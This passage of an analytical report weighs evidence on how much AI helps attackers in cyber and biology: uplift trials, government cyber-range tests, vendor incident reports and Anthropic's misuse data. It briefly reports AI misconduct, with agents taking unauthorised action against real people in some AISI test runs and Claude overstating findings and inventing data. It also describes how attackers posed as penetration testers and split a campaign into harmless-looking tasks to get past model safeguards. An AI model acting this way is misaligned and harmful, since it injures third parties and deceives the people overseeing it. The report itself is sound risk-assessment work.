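The trial had little power to detect effects within each skill level. If 20% of unaided novices had finished the easiest chain (a hypothetical figure), reliably detecting an 18-point rise would have taken about 100 novices in each group, more than the trial had in total. The 18-point difference could therefore be a real and important effect or partly luck. On the harder chains, the low completion rates in both groups show that 2025 chatbots were not enough to help most of these people finish.

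Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. AI access was assigned at random, but the comparison includes only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, including their times would make AI look less useful than it was. These estimates are still better than a security company's headline multiplier, because people without AI attempted the same challenges.

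AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If that is right, AI could affect crime mainly by increasing the number of attackers, which a trial with a fixed number of volunteers cannot measure.

Half of the AI users in RAND's trial had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people, or about one AI user in five, needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial was therefore closer to measuring what the public versions offered than Active Site's, which ran without the models' filters. RAND's trial cannot show how much the refusals reduced uplift, because it did not compare the same models with and without safeguards.

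### Who paid

None of these trials came from a company testing its own model, but most had some connection with AI developers.

| Trial | Who paid | Connection with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum; staff at six AI companies advised or helped |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | No funder named in the paper's main text | Scale AI sells services to AI developers |
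| Los Alamos | The laboratory's own research programme | OpenAI provided model access and technical help |
| RAND | Commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Tested commercial models |

The connection deserves most attention in the laboratory trial, because AI developers benefit from a finding that their models add little danger. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues disclose all this, though they declare no competing interests. They say funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The independent randomisation, blinded assessment and public analysis code are better reasons to trust the result than that assurance, because they would have made it hard for anyone to influence the outcome.

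Scale AI's incentives are less clear. It sells data and model testing to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. A finding that models are dangerous could increase demand for safety testing, but it could also embarrass customers. SecureBio also has an interest in a large effect, which makes the tests its researchers helped create look more important. Neither company's interest is enough to explain an effect this large, but a replication by people with no interest in the tests would be valuable.

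The trials are also not entirely separate. Scale AI helped with the laboratory trial's operations, and SecureBio staff advised on it. One of the computer study's authors sat on the committee that decided which laboratory participants had attended enough sessions. But the two studies reached such different results that there is little sign these links pushed them towards a shared conclusion.

### What such trials miss

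Volunteers differ from criminals in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The laboratory participants were paid by the hour. Unlike a determined attacker, they could not study the techniques at home, ask questions on internet forums or continue after eight weeks. But the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and simplified some of the tasks. The success rates are therefore poor estimates of how often an attacker would succeed, even if the comparison between the groups is sound.

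The volunteers were not expert AI users either. Everyone had four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, such as a photograph of a cell culture for the model to comment on. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that more use would not have helped, but someone skilled at questioning a model might have got more out of it. In a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect.

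Control groups may also use AI anyway, which makes its effect look smaller. If a share *c* of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − *c*) times the true one. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Even if all four had benefited fully, a true gain of 10 points would have appeared as about 9.5. If 30% of the group had benefited fully, it would have appeared as 7. As search engines build AI into their results, AI use in control groups will get harder to prevent, and a baseline without AI will become less like the internet that attackers use.

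Both biology trials with laboratory work studied novices, and a null result for novices is not evidence that experts gain nothing. Skilled attackers may gain more from AI, because they can recognise a wrong answer and may need help with only one or two steps. There is also a precedent for a skilled attacker, as the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. However, novices far outnumber experts, so even a small uplift for novices could add more attackers in total. Trials with experts are harder to run, since experts are scarce and their skills differ widely, and novel weapons have no established protocol to grade the work against.

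The most serious limitation of these trials now is that their results quickly become outdated. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results about six months after it ended. RAND published its hacking trial in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that newer AI agents had solved all the same challenges, each in under an hour.

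The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, and the post describes skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. A regular series would also show whether uplift is growing. However, even a six-month wait could be too long for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw them after a trial finds a problem.

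## Attack simulations run by public and non-profit bodies

Large trials with people take months, so RAND and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also run simulations in which AI agents attack practice systems with little or no human help. Their results help separate two doubts about a case like Unit 42's 25-minute attack. The first is that researchers staged the attack, so it may not show what would happen on a real network. The second is that the company sells protection against such attacks, so it may have picked an easy target or published only its best run.

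Independence only addresses doubts about the tester's motives. An independent tester has less reason to hide failures, but a practice network without defenders is just as unrealistic when a government builds it. Still, ignoring all simulations would discard most of the evidence about what AI agents can do by themselves.

### RAND's rerun with AI agents

In RAND's human trial, almost nobody completed the harder hacking challenges, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the publicly available models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to get around stalled processes.

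RAND had already tested people on these challenges, which gave it a baseline that most tests of agents lack. The rerun is strong evidence that agents in early 2026 could do things that most people using 2025 chatbots couldn't. It can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting the AI run commands itself instead of advising a person, because both changed at once.

The researchers concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is a reasonable inference, but they ran the agent themselves, so nobody measured how many novices would get it working. To use invented figures, if 2% of novices can finish a challenge unaided and half of all novices could get the agent to finish it, the uplift would be 48 percentage points. If only a tenth could, it would be 8 points. A new trial could measure this quite cheaply, since each challenge now takes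 less than an hour.

One model also used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that earlier intruders have weakened. If the reported results include that run, its time and cost figures are too low to represent an attack on a fresh target.

Nobody tried to detect or stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be strengthening defenders, an effect that a test of attack alone does not measure.

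### How quickly human trials age

The agents in the rerun represented what AI could do in April 2026, three months after the human trial ended. When RAND published the trial in May, its results were already out of date as a description of current AI.

AISI has estimated how fast such results go out of date in hacking. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat both trends. If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

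growth = 2^(*t*/*d*)

About nine and a half months passed between August 2025 and the trial's publication. In that time, the length of tasks AI could handle would have grown about fourfold if it doubled every 4.7 months, or slightly more than twofold if it doubled every 8 months.

These doubling times depend partly on experts' judgements of how long each task would take a person. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer. If all the estimates were too high by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. But if experts overestimated long tasks more than short ones, progress would look faster than it was.

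Some results of a trial stay valid longer than others. The results for people without AI don't depend on any model, which is why RAND could reuse its challenges as a meaningful test. A finding that AI made no difference goes out of date soonest, because it may not hold for the next model. If a trial finds that AI helped, that result is more durable, since later models will usually help at least as much unless their safeguards are stricter.

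### From undefended networks to Zero Energy

AISI's main simulations use cyber ranges, which are practice networks built for attack and defence exercises. One called "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and starts once the attacker has access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it, but this time has not been measured.

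*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power used per attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A run may therefore fail only because it reached its computing limit.

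In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports 3 successes in 10 attempts and an average of 22 completed steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few runs, two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

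AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July post, put the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. At list prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the DeepSeek model got less far. After a joint British and American government test that month, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concluded that autonomous intrusion into weakly defended company networks was no longer confined to a few closed models.

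These ranges had no defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not be sure Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. It then built harder ranges, and on December 1 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company doing commercially sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy's defences include protection software on the machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords or accounts, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control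 of the research systems.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade report, is the source of the run counts and also reports that an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 74%. But all 23 successes across the two models were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks.

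An academic test covered many more targets, though simpler ones. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that researchers tested 19 models on 300 servers, each running a vulnerable service alongside one or more secure ones. The models' success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Every server had a weakness to find, so these are not breach rates for real companies either.

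### What Zero Energy leaves out

Zorz reports that AISI gave much of its technical report to caveats:

- No security team, human or AI, was there to respond to alerts.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulated environment. The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that were meant to stand in the way.
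- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.
- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

Most of these made the attack easier, but old systems and careless users would probably have given the models more ways to break in. AISI also said that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

The missing security team may matter most. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments adding AI defenders to practice networks. In a military scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut compromised machines by 45%. The effect was large in both scenarios, but two are too few to establish how much a defender usually helps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed in March that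 attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) similarly found that agents left warning signs when they faced defences. The Astra models are newer, and Zero Energy did not test whether a security team would have caught them in time.

The effect of the safeguards is also uncertain. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI chose those attempts itself. Even if the safeguards work as well against real attackers, they would protect the public only until an open-weight model is as capable, since anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

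The NCSC still considered the result serious enough to act on. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), tells all organisations that progress in AI changes their calculation of risk. The NCSC had helped review the range's security design, so its reaction is not independent confirmation of the result.

### Comparing the reports item by item

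| | Unit 42, 25-minute attack | Unit 42, Zealot | AISI, The Last Ones | AISI, Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task described | Stages only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs counted | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failures reported | No | Examples, no count | Yes | Yes |
| Human comparison | None | None | Estimated time | No measure of help to human attackers |
| Limits stated | Few | Some | Yes | Yes, at length |

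AISI's biggest advantage is that it counts runs and failures. *AgentCyberRange* found that results varied widely from run to run, so the time from a single run means little without the others. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median time and cost. Reporting only this run would have made the model look about three times as fast as it usually was.

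Some news outlets did that. Benchmark.pl's headline, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), contrasts the five hours the attack took with the months experts spent building the defences. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so comparing the times doesn't measure uplift. Independent research can lead to misleading headlines as easily as vendor research can, but readers can correct this one because AISI published the median.

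AISI has also disclosed a serious failure of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes how agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, some of which had misconfigured instructions.

AISI does little better than Unit 42 at comparing AI with humans, because its ranges test an AI alone, with no measured human baseline. RAND's rerun offers a stronger comparison, although its human results came from an earlier experiment. AISI and RAND are not wholly separate sources, because AISI commissioned Aguirre and colleagues' trial, which supplied the challenges for RAND's rerun.

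Simulations run by public and non-profit bodies are not fully independent of industry. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build Zero Energy, and AISI relies on AI developers for access to models without their usual safeguards.

Companies can also publish fuller comparisons than Unit 42 did. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest on Hack The Box, a commercial cybersecurity training platform. About 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The contest did not assign teams at random, so the AI-assisted teams may have already been more skilled or more committed. Still, the comparison includes a human baseline and the number of teams in each group.

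### When independent results agree with vendors

By late 2026, independent and commercial testers agreed that AI had become much better at hacking. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI declared Astra its first model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The Zero Energy result is consistent with that claim, though a test on one simulated network can't confirm it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial testing company Irregular, also reports a clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. However, most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level.

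Agreement on the direction of change should raise confidence in that direction, but it is weak evidence that a vendor's numbers are accurate. A security company would probably warn that attackers were getting faster whether or not they were, so a correct warning is hardly any evidence that the company is reliable. A specific claim that could have turned out false is a better test of reliability.

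Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows how a research non-profit can check a vendor's claim. Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), mainly in exploiting flaws. This supports the exploitation half of Anthropic's claim, although many of the scores came from developers' own documents.

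The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme for securing software included up to $100 million in AI credits, so heavier spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also quotes Palo Alto Networks' claim that leading models did "a full year's worth of penetration testing effort" in under three weeks. That implies a speedup of more than 17 times, but the figure depends on a judgement of how long people would have taken, and Epoch AI did not test the claim.

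Not all of AISI's results support Unit 42's report of a 25-minute attack. Unit 42 reported in early 2025 that AI had helped at every stage of a complete attack, but no model finished The Last Ones, an undefended network, until April 2026. The two tests can both be accurate if Unit 42's target was much easier or its researchers guided the AI from stage to stage, but either would make the 25 minutes less impressive. Zero Energy makes it far more believable that an AI could now carry out such an attack alone, but it does not support the claim that AI made attackers 100 times faster in 2025.

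## Reported incidents

Practice networks such as Zero Energy show what an AI agent can do, but not how often criminals use such agents or what they gain. Records of real attacks are better evidence on both points, but they are incomplete because an attack enters the record only if someone notices it, works out what happened and makes it public.

### How an attack becomes a data point

Cases drop out or pick up the wrong label at each of five stages:

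1. Someone has to notice the attack. Quiet thefts never enter the record, and neither do most attempts that fail.
2. Someone has to investigate. Unit 42's figures cover cases serious enough for the victim's security staff to call for outside help, so they leave out attacks that the staff handled alone.
3. Investigators have to link the attack to a person or group. If they can't, one gang's campaign may look like the work of several attackers.
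4. They have to decide whether the attacker used AI.
5. The victim, the responder or an AI company has to publish the case. Palo Alto Networks states that its 2026 incident report emphasises cases that reveal emerging trends, which probably makes AI cases more likely to appear.

The fourth stage is the hardest, because attackers do much of their AI work on their own computers before they touch the victim's network. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, describes an exception from May 2026, when Sophos found about a dozen AI agents on a rogue device inside a customer's network, writing malware and testing it against security products. Sophos could prove the use of AI only because the attacker had left the whole setup on a machine the company could examine. It concluded that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can directly show.

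Investigators usually have to judge from style whether attackers used AI. In one ransomware case, Unit 42 suspected AI because the attackers' scripts had unusually thorough comments. In an extortion case, it noticed that the criminals' messages were very consistent in tone and timing. ReliaQuest's *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026), another security company's report, calls such signs "fingerprints" that mean something only in context. Careful human programmers can also write thorough comments, and a gang can keep its tone consistent by using message templates.

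Incident reports can also overstate misuse. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. It later emerged that PromptLock was most likely an academic demonstration that no criminal had used.

In an invented example, criminals carry out 10,000 attacks in a year, 1,000 of them with AI, and responders investigate 30% of each kind. The responders recognise AI in a fifth of the cases that involved it and wrongly report it in 5% of the cases that didn't, so they record 60 real AI cases and 135 false ones. The total of 195 is lower than the 300 AI cases they investigated, yet more than two-thirds of the recorded cases didn't involve AI. If responders become twice as good at recognising AI the following year, they will record twice as many real cases even if crime stays the same.

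### Why a count is not uplift

Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not measure uplift. ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* reports that attacks by AI-using attackers rose 89% in 2025. If criminals adopt AI for routine writing and coding, the count will rise even if they commit the same crimes with the same results. To measure uplift, an analyst would also need to know what those attackers would have done without AI. If 500 AI-assisted attacks succeeded and 400 of them would have succeeded anyway, AI added 100 successes.

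AI's contribution differed greatly between two of Unit 42's cases. In one, an unsophisticated criminal had already stolen the data but had no plan for extorting the victim, so he asked a language model for one. He then recorded a threat video from his bed, visibly drunk, reading the script off a screen. AI played no reported part in the theft, and he might have sent a clumsier threat without it. In the other, an insider used the company's own AI assistant to research its systems, write an attack script and fix the errors. Unit 42 judged that this person probably could not have attacked core infrastructure as effectively without help. This judgment about uplift is an investigator's opinion, since nobody observed the insider attempting the attack without AI.

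### Does AI explain the 72 minutes?

The most widely quoted figure from real cases in 2026 is 72 minutes, the time the fastest quarter of intrusions in Unit 42's latest data took to go from break-in to data theft. A year earlier, it was 285 minutes. Palo Alto Networks called this a fourfold acceleration in a post announcing its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) and listed it under the heading "AI Is Compressing the Attack Timeline".

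Other figures in the same report suggest a much smaller change. The share of cases in which thieves took data within an hour rose from 19% to 22%, and the median case still took two days. These figures are consistent with the headline ones if 72 and 285 minutes are the times by which a quarter of cases had reached data theft. On that reading, 19% of cases in 2024 took less than an hour and 25% took less than 285 minutes, so only about 6% fell in between. A small increase in very fast cases was therefore enough to cut the headline figure by three-quarters, and the share of cases faster than 72 minutes rose by at most 6 percentage points.

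The rise from 19% to 22% could also be chance. With about 500 cases in one year and 750 in the next, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 4.5 percentage points, or more if some cases had no measurable time of theft. The dates are also unclear, because the report compares calendar years but its notes on the data describe cases from October 2024 to September 2025.

If the fastest attackers did speed up, factors other than AI could explain it. Data from online business software was involved in 23% of cases in 2025, up from 18%. An intruder with a stolen login or access token for such software can start copying data almost at once. The trend is also older than the AI explanation. Palo Alto Networks had already reported that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2024 was three times as fast as in 2021, and ChatGPT was not released until late 2022. Unit 42's *2025 Global Incident Response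 Report* (2025) attributed that earlier acceleration to "automation and streamlined hacker toolkits".

Comparing intrusions with and without signs of AI would be a better test, though attackers who hid their use of AI would be counted in the wrong group. Unit 42 did not report such a comparison. It found AI in individual cases, so AI may well have saved some attackers time, but the report contains no evidence linking the 72 minutes to AI.

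The company's specialists were more cautious than its headline. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, an intern interviewed two of the unit's leaders some months after the report. Andy Piazza, senior director of threat intelligence, said that Unit 42 had not observed a meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities and that AI campaigns looked bigger in media coverage than they were. Richard Emerson, who manages reactive intelligence, put more emphasis on the change. He described ransomware in which an AI agent worked through every stage of an extortion operation, though not fully on its own. Piazza's view deserves extra weight because it doesn't help his employer sell protection against AI attacks.

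Some readers will have seen only a distorted version of the number. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers were moving "on average four times faster", but the fourfold change applied only to the fastest quarter, and the median had not changed.

ReliaQuest's annual figures have a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports that the fastest data theft took 6 minutes in 2025, compared with 4 hours 29 minutes the year before. That is about 45 times faster, but each record is a single case. The average breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another, fell by only 29%, to 34 minutes. ReliaQuest credited "automation and AI" and said that 80% of ransomware groups used one or both. Criminals were automating attacks with ordinary scripts long before language models, so the 80% could include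 groups that never used AI. A paper on AI and ransomware from MIT and the company Safe Security, since withdrawn, also had a problem with loose labels.

### Sloppier attacks, and more of them

Responders also disagree about whether AI makes attackers any better. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, reports a talk that Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, gave in November. Larson called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking "marketing nonsense". Her examples included:

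- malware that did not run, or did something quite different from what its comments described
- a fraud group, TA4903, whose lures got worse after it adopted AI, with emails that didn't match their attachments or had no text at all
- AI-written code for exploiting browser flaws that misbehaved and made enough noise for defenders to spot it easily

ReliaQuest's June report describes criminals using AI to work more efficiently. In one case, an attacker uploaded an AI-written web shell (a hidden program for controlling a server) and ran the first command only 60 seconds later. In others, attackers used AI to set up 30 to 40 phishing domains at once and to produce thousands of phishing pages for a single campaign. Yet ReliaQuest agreed with Larson that AI had not fundamentally changed how intrusions work.

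The risk formula helps reconcile the two accounts. Larson's examples mostly concern the chance that an attempt succeeds, while ReliaQuest's mostly concern the number of attempts. If AI cuts the success rate from 2% to 1% but lets each criminal try five times as often, there are still 2.5 times as many successful attacks. Neither company published the rates needed to check this. Larson's sample probably also leans towards failures, because botched AI work is easy to recognise, while a good AI-written email is hard to tell apart from other good emails.

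Evidence about ARTEX, published the same month, requires much less guesswork about whether attackers used AI. ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. The user types in a goal, and AI agents choose and run the commands. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), by the security company Check Point, reports that criminals were adopting it. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them live and open to the public.

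Check Point looked inside attackers' control panels and could see the goals they set, the models they chose and each step the agents took. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the agents in one campaign produced more than 400,000 messages across 292 targets, or about 1,370 per target, and that the attacker gave no instructions after the initial setup. This is strong evidence that criminals delegate long stretches of work to AI, but the message count doesn't measure successful break-ins, and Check Point also saw the agents make mistakes. The number of installations is also a poor guide to the number of criminals, since one person can run several and some users may be legitimate testers.

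The FBI then issued its own warning. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Eswar, 2026) reports that the warning covers operations since August 2026, some of which went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In the reported campaigns, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people in South Korea and broke into a backup service with access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Ordinary defences stopped some of the agents' techniques.

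The FBI sells no security products, so its alert addresses the concern that a vendor exaggerated the threat. But the alert is only partly independent, because its figure of more than 1,600 exposed control panels probably came from Check Point. The three-hour figure also has no baseline, and it can't be compared with Unit 42's 72 minutes, which is the time from break-in to theft.

The ARTEX findings have made some statements from earlier in the year out of date. In a July article carried by Defense One (2026), a Check Point executive told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that recent attacks did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that AI "now runs the operation". Sophos wrote in mid-2026 that fully autonomous campaigns remained unconfirmed at scale. In ARTEX, a human still set the goal, but the attacker gave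 no further orders across 292 targets, which comes close to the kind of campaign Sophos described as unconfirmed.

### What Anthropic saw on its own platform

An AI company can see an attacker's conversation with its model, which responders usually can't. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that Murray and colleagues also used. This gave 13,873 observed actions across 482 techniques.

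Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network). Responders find little direct evidence of AI partly because it is mostly used before the attack begins.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the observed or potential impact. The usual formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero in any factor makes the risk zero. Anthropic chose addition so that a case would stay visible when one part was missing.

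Suppose the three parts of the score are worth up to 30, 40 and 30 points (these weights are invented). A curious beginner with no bad intentions accidentally gets the model to produce code that could spread from computer to computer. The beginner scores 0 for threat, 35 for the model's contribution and 25 for potential impact, for a total of 60. Multiplying the parts would give zero. Adding them is therefore useful for deciding which accounts to look at first, but Guru and colleagues point out that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also can't stand in for expected harm. It doesn't measure uplift either, because Anthropic judged the model's contribution without observing what the person could do alone.

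The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also saw more people asking for help once inside a network, which suggests that behaviour did change. But they present the rising share as evidence that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which a share can't show. If Anthropic had got better at ignoring minor offenders, the share could have risen even if the number of attackers fell.

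Another finding may partly result from the scoring method. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account, and accounts that used it had an average score of 56, compared with 47 overall. But Guru and colleagues say lateral movement is one of the activities their scoring weights most heavily. They checked for this kind of circularity in their ratings of technical skill and reported no such check for lateral movement.

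The sample leaves out several groups:

- people whose misuse Anthropic never noticed
- banned accounts with too little detail to analyse, which probably means many brief or clumsy attempts
- attackers who used other companies' models or ran open-weight models themselves
- attackers who used no AI, who would be needed for a baseline

The third group may be large. According to the FBI alert, attackers running ARTEX mostly used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek Flash, because they were cheap and capable and had few visible safeguards. Criminals who move to such models no longer appear in Anthropic's data, so a fall in its numbers would not necessarily mean less misuse.

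Some of the same evidence also appears in the 2026 edition of an annual data breach study by Verizon, a telecoms company, to which Anthropic supplied 11 months of its account data. CGTN (2026) reported that Verizon concluded AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", and warned that this conclusion might already be obsolete. theCUBE Research adds that fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware development involved less common techniques with few earlier examples. Treating Verizon and Anthropic as two independent sources on how criminals use AI probably means counting many of the same accounts twice.

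The finding that attackers do familiar things with AI also depends on the catalogue, ATT&CK, because an analyst who sorts behaviour into a list of known techniques will mostly find known techniques. All 13,873 actions fitted a category in ATT&CK, but it has no category for an AI agent that plans and runs an attack by itself.

### The November 2025 campaign

Anthropic's best-known case got the maximum score of 100. In November 2025, the company announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese government. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a news article on the reaction, recounts the company's version. The hackers pretended to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' networks. They gave Claude Code the work in small tasks that each looked harmless, and it carried out 80% to 90% of the technical steps. People occasionally stepped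 in to approve an action or question a result. The group targeted about 30 organisations and stole sensitive information from several.

The share of steps carried out by AI doesn't measure uplift. If each step would have taken a person the same amount of time, handing 80% to 90% of them to AI would have cut the human work by a factor of 5 to 10, letting the same staff attack more targets. But that doesn't show that the group broke into anything it couldn't have reached without AI, and a state-backed group probably had skilled people already.

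Anthropic did not name the victims, explain how it detected the attacks or show why it held China responsible, and outside researchers complained that they could not check its account without these details. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking. Critics also pointed out that the hackers used common open-source tools that defenders already know. Anthropic admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data.

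AISI's tests and the ARTEX campaigns have shown agents carrying out many-step tasks without human input. Some researchers had objected to Anthropic's account on the grounds that agents could not yet do this. The new evidence makes the account more believable than it was in 2025, but it can't confirm who the attackers were, how many victims they robbed or how much of the work Claude did.

Anthropic added some detail in June 2026, when Guru and colleagues reported that the group used 30 techniques, connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. These details come from the company that made the original claim. Sophos calls the case the closest to autonomous operation on public record at the time, but cites Anthropic's disclosure. The complaint about missing evidence will stand until a victim, a government or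 another investigator publishes its own evidence.

### Police, insurers and criminal forums

Police records come from victims who want their money back and, unlike vendors, have no product to sell. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center listed AI separately in its annual figures for the first time. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives the totals.

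| | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss | $20,700 | $39,900 | |

The average loss is almost twice as high when a complaint mentions AI, but that does not show that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal. Investment scams made up 71% of AI-related losses ($632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*), but about 41% of all losses. If victims lose more in investment scams than in most other frauds, the mix of crimes could explain much of the difference.

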